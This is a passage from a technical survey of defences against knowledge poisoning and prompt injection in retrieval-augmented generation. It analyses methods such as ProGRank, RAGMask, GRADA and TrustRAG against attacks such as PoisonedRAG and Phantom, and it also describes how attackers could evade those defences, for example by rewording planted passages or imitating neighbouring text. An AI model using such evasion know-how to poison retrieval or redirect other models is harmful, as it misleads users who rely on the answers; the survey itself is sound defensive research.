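The term ρ(1−ρ)‖a‖² is the variation caused by the concentrated part appearing in some runs and not others. A large a lowers consistency. When a passage's relevance is spread over all its words, a is close to zero, so only the noise is left and the passage looks consistent.

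In the reported tests, ProGRank stopped nearly all attacks. Yin and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the three usual sets and added poison to a pool of 50 clean passages for each question. They tested PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, which alternates between tuning its text for the retriever and for the language model. Across the nine combinations of attack and question set, the ASR was 52% to 97% without a defence and at most 3.2% with ProGRank. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a poisoned passage appeared in the top 50 for only about 30% of questions. Because each pool had exactly 50 clean passages, ProGRank must have ranked every clean passage above every poisoned one for the other 70%.

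The defended systems did not always give the correct answer when they avoided the attacker's. Under attack, they gave the correct answer, without the attacker's, to an average of 39% of questions on HotpotQA, 38% on Natural Questions and 45% on MS MARCO. The prompt allowed the model to reply that it didn't know. Yin and colleagues also ran attacks designed to evade ProGRank itself, and the average ASR stayed below 5% on all three sets. They do not explain how they optimised these attacks, so it is difficult to judge how demanding the test was.

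The choice of attacks matters more, because all three rely on gradient-based tuning, including PoisonedRAG, which Yin and colleagues ran in its HotFlip version. They did not test the black-box version, which involves no tuning, and they say they do not expect every poisoned passage to be unstable. They also did not test a search over a full collection. The method took 4.7 seconds per query on these small pools, and it needs the parameters of the retriever or of a similar substitute model.

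### Splitting and masking the passage

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) looks for fragility in the text alone, without gradients. Its first method, RAGPart, divides each passage into N fragments and computes a vector for each fragment. It then averages the vectors in every group of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3 there are ten groups, so each passage has ten vectors instead of one. The system runs a separate search for each group and keeps the passages that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

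This works because a fragment of an ordinary passage usually has a vector close to that of the whole passage. Some dense retrievers, such as Contriever, encourage this in training by treating a random excerpt and its full document as a matching pair. Averaging the fragments' vectors therefore still represents an ordinary passage fairly well, but it greatly reduces the influence of words planted in one fragment when the other two are about something else.

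Pathmanathan and colleagues work out when the poison should fall short of a majority. They assume that a group behaves as poisoned only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. With n of the N fragments poisoned, the condition is

C(N, k) − C(N−n, k) − n · C(N−n, k−1) < ½ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k fragments from N. For five fragments in groups of three, two poisoned fragments spoil 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 of the ten groups, which is well short of half. Three poisoned fragments spoil seven, and the protection fails. If one fragment were enough to spoil a group, as when the system joins the text of the fragments before encoding it, even two would spoil nine of the ten. The assumption that a lone poisoned fragment is harmless carries much of the argument, and it is a simplification of how averaging works rather than a proven fact. The majority also gives no firm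 guarantee when the system keeps several passages, because a poisoned one can take a lower place without winning a majority.

RAGMask checks passages after retrieval, without changing the collection. It fetches more passages than it needs, hides one short stretch of a passage at a time, and recomputes the similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by at least a small threshold δ, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then scores the remaining text of each passage and keeps the highest-scoring passages. For example, with δ = 0.01, if hiding ten tokens lowers a passage's similarity from 0.80 to 0.75, RAGMask deletes those tokens and scores the passage without them. RAGPart's vectors can be computed before any query arrives, whereas RAGMask needs an extra run of the encoder for every stretch of every candidate.

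Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on documents that were unrelated to the query but that an attacker had altered so the retriever would return them. Their ASR is the share of queries for which the retriever returned at least one of these documents, so it does not measure the effect on a language model's answers. They used HotFlip, a copied query, and their own attack, AdvRAGgen, in which a trained language model rewrites the document to blend in the subject of the query. The results below are for Contriever on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a set of questions about finance.

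| Attack | Natural Questions: no defence / RAGPart / RAGMask | FiQA: no defence / RAGPart / RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 87% / 0% / 7% | 95% / 0% / 1% |
| HotFlip, spread through the text | 85% / 4% / 9% | 92% / 6% / 3% |
| Copied query | 78% / 3% / 4% | 85% / 1% / 3% |
| AdvRAGgen | 91% / 6% / 8% | 94% / 11% / 7% |

With these settings, no attack on any of the four retrievers tested exceeded 14% against RAGPart or 9% against RAGMask. The results for copied queries and AdvRAGgen are the most informative because both kinds of text are fluent. Their average perplexities on Natural Questions were 119 and 74, below the 143 of the unpoisoned documents, so a perplexity filter would pass them. The fragility tests still caught them because the original documents were about something else and only the added wording connected them to the query.

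RAGMask depends heavily on its threshold, δ. Against AdvRAGgen on FiQA, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the attack success rate from 7% to 49%. A low threshold is safer, but RAGMask then also deletes the words that make a benign passage relevant, so the system loses some useful results.

### When the false passage is on topic

Every document in these tests was off topic before the attacker changed it. Pathmanathan and colleagues say their methods may fail when the document was already on topic. For example, if a query asks where Mount Everest is, one passage might place it between Nepal and Tibet and another might place it in Spain. Both passages are entirely about the mountain's location, so hiding its name will lower the similarity of both, and hiding the country will probably affect both to a similar degree. The false passage may be fragile, but no more so than the true one. In Yin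 and colleagues' model, its concentrated part a is no larger than that of an honest passage.

The black-box version of PoisonedRAG produces almost exactly this kind of text. RAGMask might delete the copied question, but the false claim that remains is still about the subject, and in Zou and colleagues' tests the retriever often returned such claims even without the question attached. The low figures for copied queries in the table above therefore do not apply to PoisonedRAG, even though both attacks insert the question word for word.

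Fragility is a much better sign of text tuned to one retriever. In SilentRetrieval, the poisoned passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries when Qian tuned the original passage's wording before adding the false sentence, and for 38.2% without that tuning. The share averaged 64.7% when the system used a different retriever from the one the text was tuned for. A fragility test might therefore work better against SilentRetrieval than a perplexity filter, though this is a conjecture.

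An attacker who finds that tuned text no longer works can stop tuning. With PoisonedRAG, the attacker loses little by doing so, because the black-box version succeeded about as often as the one with access to the retriever's parameters. The near-zero rates reported for ProGRank may therefore overstate how well it would protect a real system, since it was not designed to catch untuned text.

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that no defense at the retrieval stage can stop an on-topic falsehood, because a retriever encodes what a passage is about and not whether it is true. This seems right for a method that uses only one passage's similarity to the query. It doesn't follow for every method that acts before the language model answers, because a system can also compare passages with one another or examine features of a passage other than its similarity score.

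### Signs other than similarity

A cross-encoder reranker computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations, before it reduces them to a single relevance score. Some of these activations might differ for poisoned text even when the score does not. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on them. The system, CEG-RAG, estimates whether a retrieved context contains poison and which passages are responsible, then replaces the suspicious ones before the language model answers. On the three usual question sets, it detected more than 85% of poisoned contexts and located more than 88.4% of the poisoned passages, with very few false alarms. It reduced the ASR by 88.74% on average.

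Unlike the fragility tests, this approach could in principle catch a fluent, on-topic falsehood. But the activations come from a model trained to judge relevance rather than truth, so the detector may be recognising how the attack's passages are typically written. The reported rates are for one poisoning attack, and the detector might miss passages written in another style.

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues observe that a PoisonedRAG passage contains little besides the question and its false answer. Their method, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage alone. It then counts how often words similar to those in the question or the answer occur in the passage, divides that count by the number of different words in the passage, and discards the passage if the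 result is 0.2 or more. For example, a passage with 60 different words and 15 such occurrences has a density of 0.25 and is removed, while one with nine occurrences has a density of 0.15 and stays.

Edemacu and colleagues report performance close to that of an unattacked RAG system. But they found the threshold hard to choose, so they built a second version, ML-FilterRAG, which feeds density, perplexity and other features to a trained classifier. They trained the classifier on poisoned passages for the same target questions used in the test, which makes the task easier than it would be in use. Density also has little to do with falsehood. "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI" is as dense as the same sentence with Tim Cook's name, so the filter would discard a short, direct, correct answer along with the poison. An attacker could also lower the density by surrounding the false claim with ordinary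 prose, as SilentRetrieval already does.

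## Ranking passages by their similarity to one another

A fluent but false passage on the right topic can pass almost any test that compares it only with the query. A ranking method can also compare it with the other retrieved passages. An attacker can guess the question and copy it into the planted passage, but often cannot see which benign passages the retriever will return alongside it. The planted passage may therefore be more similar to the query than to the other passages.

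GRADA (Graph-based Reranking against Adversarial Documents Attack) relies on this mismatch. Zheng and colleagues, who presented it at the natural language processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, assume that a lone poisoned passage resembles the query more than it resembles the benign passages. Benign passages on one subject tend to share names, facts and vocabulary. In an illustrative example, they give an average similarity of 0.82 among benign passages and 0.35 between a poisoned passage and the benign ones. GRADA builds a network from the similarities between candidate passages and favours those with the strongest ties to the rest. It needs no training and makes no calls to a language model.

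### From web links to similar texts

The calculation comes from PageRank, the first algorithm that Google used to order its search results. PageRank scores a web page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more when it comes from a page that itself has a high score. The scores can be defined precisely by imagining someone who browses the web forever. At each step she clicks a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's score is the share of her time she spends on it. The jumps stop her from getting stuck in a group of pages that link only to one another.

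Links were useful evidence because they usually came from other people, although a link farm could fake them. Most text collections have no links. Kurland and Lee's *PageRank without Hyperlinks* (2005) proposed computing them from the text. They took a search engine's top 50 documents for a query and built a language model from each, which at that time could mean a simple table of word probabilities. They drew a link from one document to another if the second document's table predicted the first document's words well.

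These links have a direction. Suppose one document reads "Toronto Sheffield Salvador" and another reads "Salvador Salvador Salvador". The first predicts the second fairly well, because a third of its own words are "Salvador". The second gives almost no probability to "Toronto" or "Sheffield". If the second document is important, the first probably has some importance too, but the reverse doesn't follow, since the first could be important because of Toronto. Kurland and Lee kept only the strongest links from each document (four or nine was often the best number) and computed how central each document was in the resulting network. The final score was

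centrality(d) × p_d(q)

where p_d(q) measures how well document d predicts the query. On four standard test collections, this moved relevant documents towards the top of the list.

Kurland and Lee point out that a link computed from text is noisier evidence than a hyperlink, which often means that a person has judged two pages to be related. They did not consider attackers, who pose a more serious problem than noise. Because nobody has to approve a similarity link, an attacker who knows what the neighbouring passages look like can create one by writing similar text. GRADA's protection therefore depends on the attacker having imitated the question rather than the neighbouring passages.

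### Two ways to weight a link

GRADA treats each of the M passages in the candidate pool as a node and gives every pair of passages i and j a weight w_ij. Zheng and colleagues propose two kinds of weight. The simpler one, D2DSIM, is the similarity of the two passages:

w_ij = sim(i, j)

The D2DSIM-EBD version measures the similarity of two passages by comparing their embeddings. The D2DSIM-BM25 version uses one passage as the query and scores the other against it with BM25.

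The hybrid weight, HRSIM, subtracts a penalty for similarity to the query q:

w_ij = max( sim(i, j) − α [ sim(i, q) + sim(j, q) ], 0 )

(The printed formula repeats the query term for one passage, but the accompanying text shows that it should add the terms for both passages.) The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and taking the maximum with zero prevents negative weights, which would make no sense in the next step. If α = 0 and no similarities are negative, HRSIM is the same as D2DSIM.

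Rearranged, the formula keeps a link only if sim(i, j) is greater than 2α times the average of the two query similarities. Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.4, so two passages must resemble each other more than 80% as much as they resemble the query on average. Benign passages about the same thing can usually meet this condition. A passage that starts with a copy of the question raises the threshold for all of its links, while each benign passage faces the higher threshold only on its link to the poisoned passage.

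GRADA can penalise close matches to the query because the retriever has already filtered for relevance, putting only the M best matches into the pool. Within this pool, an unusually close match is partly a sign of quality and partly a sign of manipulation. HRSIM doesn't distinguish between the two, so an honest passage that happens to repeat the question's wording incurs the same penalty.

### How the scores spread

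Every passage starts with a score of 1/M. GRADA then repeatedly updates the scores with the rule

s_i ← (1 − d)/M + d Σ_j ( w_ij / Σ_k w_jk ) s_j

where d is the damping factor, 0.85. Each passage j splits its current score among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of its links. Passage i collects its portions from all of them, keeps 85% of the total, and adds a small equal share that every passage gets regardless of its links. When the scores have settled, the n highest passages become the context.

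Two consequences of this rule help explain GRADA's behaviour. The first is that, on a small, densely connected pool, GRADA ranks passages more or less by the sum of their similarities to the others. When similarity is symmetric, as cosine similarity is, and links connect the whole pool, the same process without damping would settle at scores exactly proportional to each passage's total link weight. Damping pulls the scores somewhat closer together. PageRank's ability to distinguish important neighbours from unimportant ones therefore has little effect on such a pool.

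The other consequence is that two passages linked only to each other score much higher than a passage with no links. In a pool of ten, a passage with no links ends with only the equal share, 0.015. The two linked passages give each other their whole scores at every step, and both settle at 1/M, or 0.1, however weak their link is. This can rescue a pair of benign passages on a side topic, but it would also rescue a pair of poisoned ones.

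### An example with four passages

Suppose three benign passages, a, b and c, have query similarities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and one poisoned passage, p, has 0.95. Ranking by relevance puts p first. The next table gives the similarity of each pair and the HRSIM weight for α = 0.4.

| Pair | Similarity (the D2DSIM weight) | HRSIM penalty | HRSIM weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.70 | 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46 | 0.24 |
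| a and c | 0.60 | 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44 | 0.16 |
| b and c | 0.65 | 0.4 × 1.05 = 0.42 | 0.23 |
| p and a | 0.45 | 0.4 × 1.55 = 0.62 | 0 |
| p and b | 0.40 | 0.4 × 1.50 = 0.60 | 0 |
| p and c | 0.40 | 0.4 × 1.45 = 0.58 | 0 |

HRSIM cuts all three of p's links. All four passages start with a score of 0.25. In the first round, b receives 60% of a's score (0.24 out of a's total weight of 0.40) and 59% of c's (0.23 out of 0.39). Its new score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.150 + 0.147), or about 0.29. Passage p receives nothing, so its score falls to 0.0375. After more rounds, the scores settle as follows.

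| Passage | Query similarity | Score with D2DSIM | Score with HRSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| p | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The HRSIM scores add up to only 0.79 because p has no neighbours to pass its score to, but this doesn't affect the order.

Both weights put p last, so a system that kept three passages would discard it either way, but the margins are very different. If p were written more in the style of its neighbours, so that its similarity to each of them was 0.65, its score with D2DSIM would rise to 0.25, slightly above that of c, and the system would discard c instead. With HRSIM, p would regain three weak links with weights of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, and its score would be about 0.12, still far below the rest.

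Kurland and Lee's older method, which multiplies centrality by relevance, would be a poor defence. Multiplying the D2DSIM scores above by the query similarities gives 0.19 for p, 0.16 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.13 for c. This returns the poisoned passage, p, to first place, although the network had ranked it last. Multiplication makes sense when a close match to the query is reliable evidence of relevance, but not when an attacker has manufactured the match.

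### Why the scores start out equal

Zheng and colleagues also tried giving each passage a starting score in proportion to its similarity to the query. More of the poisoned passages then ranked between fifth and eighth instead of lower. They attribute this to the poisoned passages' high starting scores, which the network may be unable to offset when the links between passages are weak. They saw this most often on HotpotQA.

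Under the rule as given above, each round shrinks the influence of the initial scores by at least 15%, so if the process runs for long enough, it gives the same result whatever those scores were. Query similarity can have a lasting effect only if the process stops early or if query similarity also replaces the equal share, (1 − d)/M, that every passage receives in every round. The second seems more likely. In PageRank's terms, the person browsing would then jump more often to the passages that match the query.

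In the four-passage example, this change would raise p's score from 0.20 to 0.22 with D2DSIM and from 0.04 to 0.05 with HRSIM, without changing its rank in either case. The danger is greater when many links are missing. If HRSIM cut every link in a pool, each passage's score would come only from its share of the jumps. Equal shares would produce a tie, but shares based on query similarity would restore the retriever's original ranking, with the poisoned passage on top. HotpotQA comes closer to this extreme than the other datasets because of its multi-hop questions.

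### Results under attack

In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues used one poisoned passage per question, M = 10 and n = 5, with 100 questions from each set and three random seeds. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, first without a defence and then with HRSIM.

| Language model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
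| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.0% → 10.0% | 55.7% → 3.0% | 46.5% → 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% → 5.0% | 29.3% → 1.0% | 24.0% → 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-70b | 57.7% → 8.3% | 56.7% → 2.7% | 54.3% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 62.0% → 7.7% | 50.3% → 5.3% | 49.0% → 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 47.7% → 7.3% | 43.3% → 1.0% | 38.0% → 8.3% |

The reduction is large enough to leave no serious doubt that HRSIM works against this attack, but the exact figures are less certain. The variation between seeds, often less than one point, reflects only the randomness of the runs. With 100 questions, an observed rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%.

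Plain similarity lowered the ASR much less. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, D2DSIM-EBD lowered it to 26.1% on Natural Questions and 29.0% on MS MARCO, and D2DSIM-BM25 lowered it to 13.5% and 16.5%. On HotpotQA, either version lowered it by only about ten percentage points.

The choice of retriever doesn't seem critical. When Zheng and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different dense retriever, bge-small-en-v1.5, HRSIM lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 41.3% to 5.3%.

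When HRSIM lowered the ASR, the number of correct answers usually rose. Under attack, it raised GPT-4o's exact match (EM) from 38% to 64% on Natural Questions, from 46% to 67% on MS MARCO, and from 40% to 50% on HotpotQA. But with Llama3.1-70b on HotpotQA, the ASR fell by 49 points while EM barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. HRSIM probably removed needed passages along with the poisoned one, and it also lowers accuracy on HotpotQA when there is no attack.

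### Prompt injection

Even plain similarity was enough against the prompt injection attack PIA on two of the three datasets. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, D2DSIM-EBD lowered the ASR from 98.0% to 2.0% on Natural Questions and from 88.0% to 3.0% on MS MARCO. An instruction to a language model looks nothing like an encyclopaedia article, so a passage containing one has low similarity to the other retrieved passages, whatever the question is.

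HRSIM was again less effective on HotpotQA, where it lowered PIA's success rate only from 100% to 27%. The rates were similar with stronger models, at 25% for GPT-4o, 26% for Llama3.1-70b and 27% for Qwen2.5-14b. They varied little because the ranking left the poisoned passage in the context for 26% of the HotpotQA questions, and the models followed its instruction nearly every time they received it. HRSIM was also less effective on HotpotQA against Phantom, the attack that depends on a trigger phrase. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it reduced Phantom's success rate to zero on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but only from 99% to 23% on HotpotQA.

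Oddly, Qwen2.5-7b carried out PIA's instruction more often with D2DSIM (on 12% to 15% of the HotpotQA questions) than without a defence (5.3%). Despite that low rate, the attack on the undefended system still cut the model's EM roughly in half, to 22.7%. Reranking may have moved the passage to a position where this model was more likely to follow the instruction. If so, a reranker that fails to remove an injected instruction could occasionally make the attack more effective.

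### Does the premise hold?

Zheng and colleagues also counted how often the poisoned passage was still in the context after reranking. This tests GRADA's premise more directly than the ASR does, because it doesn't depend on how the language model responds. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions in which the passage remained for D2DSIM-EBD, D2DSIM-BM25 and HRSIM, in that order.

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
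|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84 / 64 / 19 | 55 / 25 / 13 | 69 / 34 / 19 |
| PoisonedRAG with HotFlip | 66 / 53 / 18 | 20 / 16 / 8 | 22 / 15 / 8 |
| PIA | 52 / 35 / 26 | 6 / 6 / 7 | 10 / 2 / 1 |
| Phantom | 49 / 32 / 20 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 10 / 2 / 2 |

Picking five of the ten passages at random would keep the poisoned one half of the time. Against PoisonedRAG, D2DSIM-EBD kept it 55%, 69% and 84% of the time, so it did worse than chance on all three sets. Measured by embeddings, a black-box PoisonedRAG passage is therefore usually at least as central as the typical benign passage in its pool. The premise that it resembles its neighbours only weakly is wrong for this attack, and the contrast between 0.82 and 0.35 cannot be typical of it.

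This is less surprising given that a PoisonedRAG passage is fluent, names the subject of the question and makes a claim about it, while the lower-ranked passages in a pool often do not. For the HotpotQA question about Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue, the retrieved passages included one about the estates of two film stars and another about a fictional tower owned by a comic-book villain. The poisoned passage mentioned both real buildings, so it had more in common with the useful passages than these two did. The premise would be more accurate as a comparison between poisoned passages and the best benign ones, but a reranker can't identify those in advance.

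The premise holds much better for the other attacks, at least outside HotpotQA. HotFlip's word substitutions make a passage more similar to the query but less similar to ordinary prose. On Natural Questions, D2DSIM-EBD left only 20% of the passages with these substitutions in the context, compared with 55% of those without them. An attacker who can read the retriever's parameters would therefore do better not to use them, as was also the case against the fragility tests.

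BM25 works better than embeddings for D2DSIM, perhaps because two texts on the same topic nearly always have similar embeddings, while a high BM25 score requires them to share particular words. Benign passages about one subject often repeat the same uncommon names and terms. A language model that invents a false account of the subject will reproduce only some of them. Even so, D2DSIM-BM25 kept PoisonedRAG's passage for 64% of the HotpotQA questions, which is again worse than chance.

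GRADA therefore works against PoisonedRAG mainly because of the query penalty. The copied question usually makes the poisoned passage the closest match in the pool, so simply discarding the passage that best matches the query might work even better against this attack. But that rule would also discard the best match on every ordinary query, and HRSIM is less drastic. If the benign passage a in the example had a query similarity of 0.95, its links to b and c would shrink to 0.10 and 0.02, but they would not disappear, because a resembles b and c. These links give a highly relevant passage a chance to rank well despite the penalty. A direct comparison with the simpler rule would show how much this helps in practice.

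Reranking can help by removing the poisoned passage or by moving it to a less influential position, and the counts also help separate these two effects. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG passages that reached GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded a little under half of the time on MS MARCO. With HRSIM, the poisoned passage reached the model on 19% of questions and the attack succeeded on 8.5%, so the success rate once a passage reached the model was still a little under half. This rate also hardly changed on HotpotQA. Only on Natural Questions did the passages that reached the model seem less persuasive, with three successes in about thirteen cases, which is too few to support a conclusion. Most of HRSIM's benefit therefore comes from removing the poisoned passage.

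With D2DSIM-BM25 on Natural Questions, GPT-4o was scored as following PIA's instruction on 10.7% of questions, even though PIA's passage was in the context for only 6%. The tables reporting these figures may come from different runs, or the scoring may count some responses that the passage did not cause. Either way, small differences between the variants of GRADA deserve little weight.

### Choosing the penalty

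Zheng and colleagues varied α on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo. As α increased from zero, the number of poisoned passages in the context fell to a minimum at 0.3 and began to rise again after 0.8. The ASR followed a similar course from 0.3 upwards. EM was lowest at 0.7. They chose 0.4 because all three measures were near their best there and a larger penalty could exclude too many relevant passages.

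The four-passage example has the same pattern. The last of p's links disappears when α reaches 0.29, and the first link between benign passages disappears at about 0.55. Between these values, HRSIM isolates p and leaves the benign passages connected. Above 0.62 no links are left, and all four passages have the same score. The order then depends on how the software breaks ties. If it keeps the retriever's order, the poisoned passage is first again, which may be why the count of poisoned passages rose at high values of α.

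The width of this safe range depends on the data. If benign passages are only loosely related, as on HotpotQA, their links disappear at a lower α, and the value that isolates the poison may also cut off passages needed for the answer. The value of 0.4 was chosen on Natural Questions, which is also used for the main results, so the figures for that set may be slightly too favorable. The large reductions on the other two sets suggest this is a minor problem.

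A value of α that works for BM25 may not work for cosine similarity. HRSIM subtracts query similarities from a similarity between passages, so the result depends on the typical relative sizes of these numbers. A BM25 score is a sum over the words of the query, which can number a hundred when the query is a whole passage but perhaps ten when it is a real question. Raw BM25 scores between passages can therefore be much larger than those between a passage and the question, and subtracting 0.4 times the passage-question scores is a fairly mild penalty for benign pairs. Cosine similarities all lie on the same scale, and some embedding models give fairly high values to almost any two texts on the same topic.

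Suppose that with such a model two benign passages have a similarity of 0.90 to each other and 0.80 to the query, while the poisoned passage has a similarity of 0.80 to each of them and 0.95 to the query. With α = 0.4, the link between the benign passages has a weight of 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26, and each of the poisoned passage's links has a weight of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. With α = 0.5, the benign link has a weight of 0.10 and the poisoned passage has no links. An operator who changes the similarity measure should therefore tune α again.

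Zheng and colleagues tested HRSIM with other measures of similarity between passages on MS MARCO. The retriever's embeddings and those of SBERT, a model built for comparing sentences, worked well against PoisonedRAG and PIA, but BM25 did best, leaving the poisoned passage in the context for only 14 of 100 questions. BGE-reranker, a cross-encoder, did poorly, which they attribute to the fact that it was trained to match passages with queries rather than with other passages. If α stayed at 0.4 throughout, the comparison may understate how well the alternatives to BM25 could do.

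### Choosing the size of the pool

GRADA can remove a passage only if the pool contains another to replace it. With M = n, every retrieved passage goes into the context and only the order changes. When Zheng and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO, reordering alone lowered the ASR by 17%, to 21%. When they retrieved more than n passages and kept the best n, the ASR fell to 10%. The first result need not conflict with the finding that most of the benefit comes from removal, because the two tests involve different passages. With M = n, a poisoned passage that GRADA ranks last stays at the bottom of the context, where it may do less harm. A larger pool lets GRADA remove that passage, so the only poisoned passages left are the few it ranked fairly high.

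M should be at least 2n so that GRADA can remove a poisoned passage that is less central than most of the pool, even if it isn't the least central. A single poisoned passage is left out of the context when at least n benign passages score higher. If n is 5 and M is 6, it must score below all five benign passages, so it stays in the context if even one benign passage on a side topic scores lower. With M = 10, it needs to score below only five of the nine benign passages, which is a much easier condition to meet.

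A larger pool also brings in more off-topic passages, because the extra ones come from further down the retriever's list, and they start with the same score as the best matches. If several of them share an irrelevant topic, they raise one another's scores and may displace a passage that contains the answer. The query penalty makes this worse because it takes the least from passages that match the question poorly.

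## Treating very similar passages as suspicious

An attacker who adds five passages for one question usually writes them all to support the same false answer, often with the same language model. The passages resemble one another more closely than independent texts on a subject tend to. Several defences therefore treat a group of very similar passages as evidence of poisoning, whereas GRADA assumes that a well-connected passage is probably safe.

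Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, attribute the resemblance between poisoned passages to the way PoisonedRAG works. The attack uses one model to write several versions of the same false claim, varying only the randomness of its output. The copied question makes the passages even more alike. Two 40-word passages that open with the same ten-word question share a quarter of their words, in the same order, from the question alone. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the passages retrieved for one Natural Questions query, a single poisoned passage lay among the clean ones, but more than two formed a separate cluster.

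### Splitting the context in two

TrustRAG's first stage looks for such a clump by using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the passages into two groups. K-means starts with two centres and assigns each passage's embedding to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats the denser group as suspicious.

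K-means always returns two groups, even when there has been no attack, so the system needs a way to tell when the suspect group is clean and should be kept. TrustRAG checks for shared wording with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If two 40-word passages share 12 words in this way, their score is 12/40, or 0.30. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of poisoned passages scored much higher than pairs containing a clean one. They set the threshold at 0.25 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for cosine similarity.

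In most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the system retrieves five passages and the attacker adds between one and five. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B. They define ASR as the share of questions on which the attack misled the model into a wrong answer. Some responses evidently count as both correct and misled.

| Poisoned passages added | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
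|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well when there are two or more poisoned passages. The bump at four poisoned passages appears with all three language models and on all three question sets, so it is probably real. With four poisoned passages and one benign one, K-means may sometimes group a poisoned passage with the benign one, and both are then kept.

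The first stage does almost nothing against a single poisoned passage, as Zhou and colleagues intended. With no second copy to compare, the ROUGE-L check keeps the group and leaves the poisoned passage for the next stage. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned passages found with the share of removed passages that were poisoned. With one of their embedding models, F1 was 84.9 out of 100 for two poisoned passages and 3.1 for one. The filter therefore probably doesn't explain the drop from 73% to 50% in the first row, but a difference in prompts might.

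### Consulting the model's memory

In TrustRAG's second stage, the language model first writes a short passage without using the retrieved text, or indicates that it lacks the information to do so. It then reads this passage together with the retrieved ones, discards those that conflict with the rest, are irrelevant or seem to dictate an answer, and summarises what is left. Finally, it compares the summary with its own passage and answers from whichever seems more reliable.

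This stage provides most of the protection against a single poisoned passage. With GPT-4o, the full system lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 48% to 6% on HotpotQA, from 39% to 4% on Natural Questions and from 24% to 8% on MS MARCO. Prompt injection succeeded on at most 3% of questions in each dataset. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's recollection, the attack success rate for a single passage on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B rose from 9% to 34%.

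One of their examples shows that a correct answer can depend on the model's memory. The question was how many seasons there are of *The O.C.*, an American television drama. The retriever returned two poisoned passages that gave the answer as five, and the first stage removed both. Of the three passages left, one described a catchphrase from the series and two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also abbreviated OC. The model correctly answered four, although none of these passages helped.

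In the most heavily poisoned tests, the attacker adds five passages and the system retrieves five, so a successful filter would often leave almost no context. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 83% of Natural Questions correctly, so most of those answers must have come from memory. Yet it answered only 70% correctly when asked directly without retrieval. On HotpotQA, it scored 67% with the defence and 38% when asked directly. Asking the model to write down what it knows before answering may help it recall more, though such large increases are surprising. A defence that relies on the model's memory is also likely to do better on these public question sets than on questions about a company's internal files or last week's news, where the model would know much less to compare with the retrieved text.

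There is some evidence that the method also works against errors that no attacker planted. Zhou and colleagues tried it on RedditQA, a set of questions paired with Reddit posts that contain ordinary factual errors. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 72.2%, and the share of answers that followed the errors fell from 43.8% to 11.9%.

### Rewording the poisoned passages

An attacker can avoid forming a tight group by making the poisoned passages less alike. Zhou and colleagues tested this by varying the passages' meaning, logic and style. They used Mistral-Nemo-12B as the language model and five poisoned passages per question. The table compares the varied passages with ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, which begin with a copy of the question. Its middle columns give the poisoned share of the context before and after the first stage.

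| Question set and type of poison | Before the first stage | After the first stage | ASR with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, ordinary | 95.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, reworded | 29.2% | 22.0% | 8% |
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 4% |
| HotpotQA, reworded | 87.6% | 50.0% | 18% |

Rewording defeats most of the clustering. Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker gains little from this, because only passages that resemble one another can mislead the model and the first stage catches those. The results for Natural Questions partly support this argument, since far fewer of the reworded passages reached the context. But for HotpotQA, nearly all of them did, and with the second stage alone they succeeded 22% of the time, not much less than the 27% for the ordinary ones. The low rates in the last column therefore depend mainly on the model detecting the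 falsehood.

### Asking for a second reason before removing a passage

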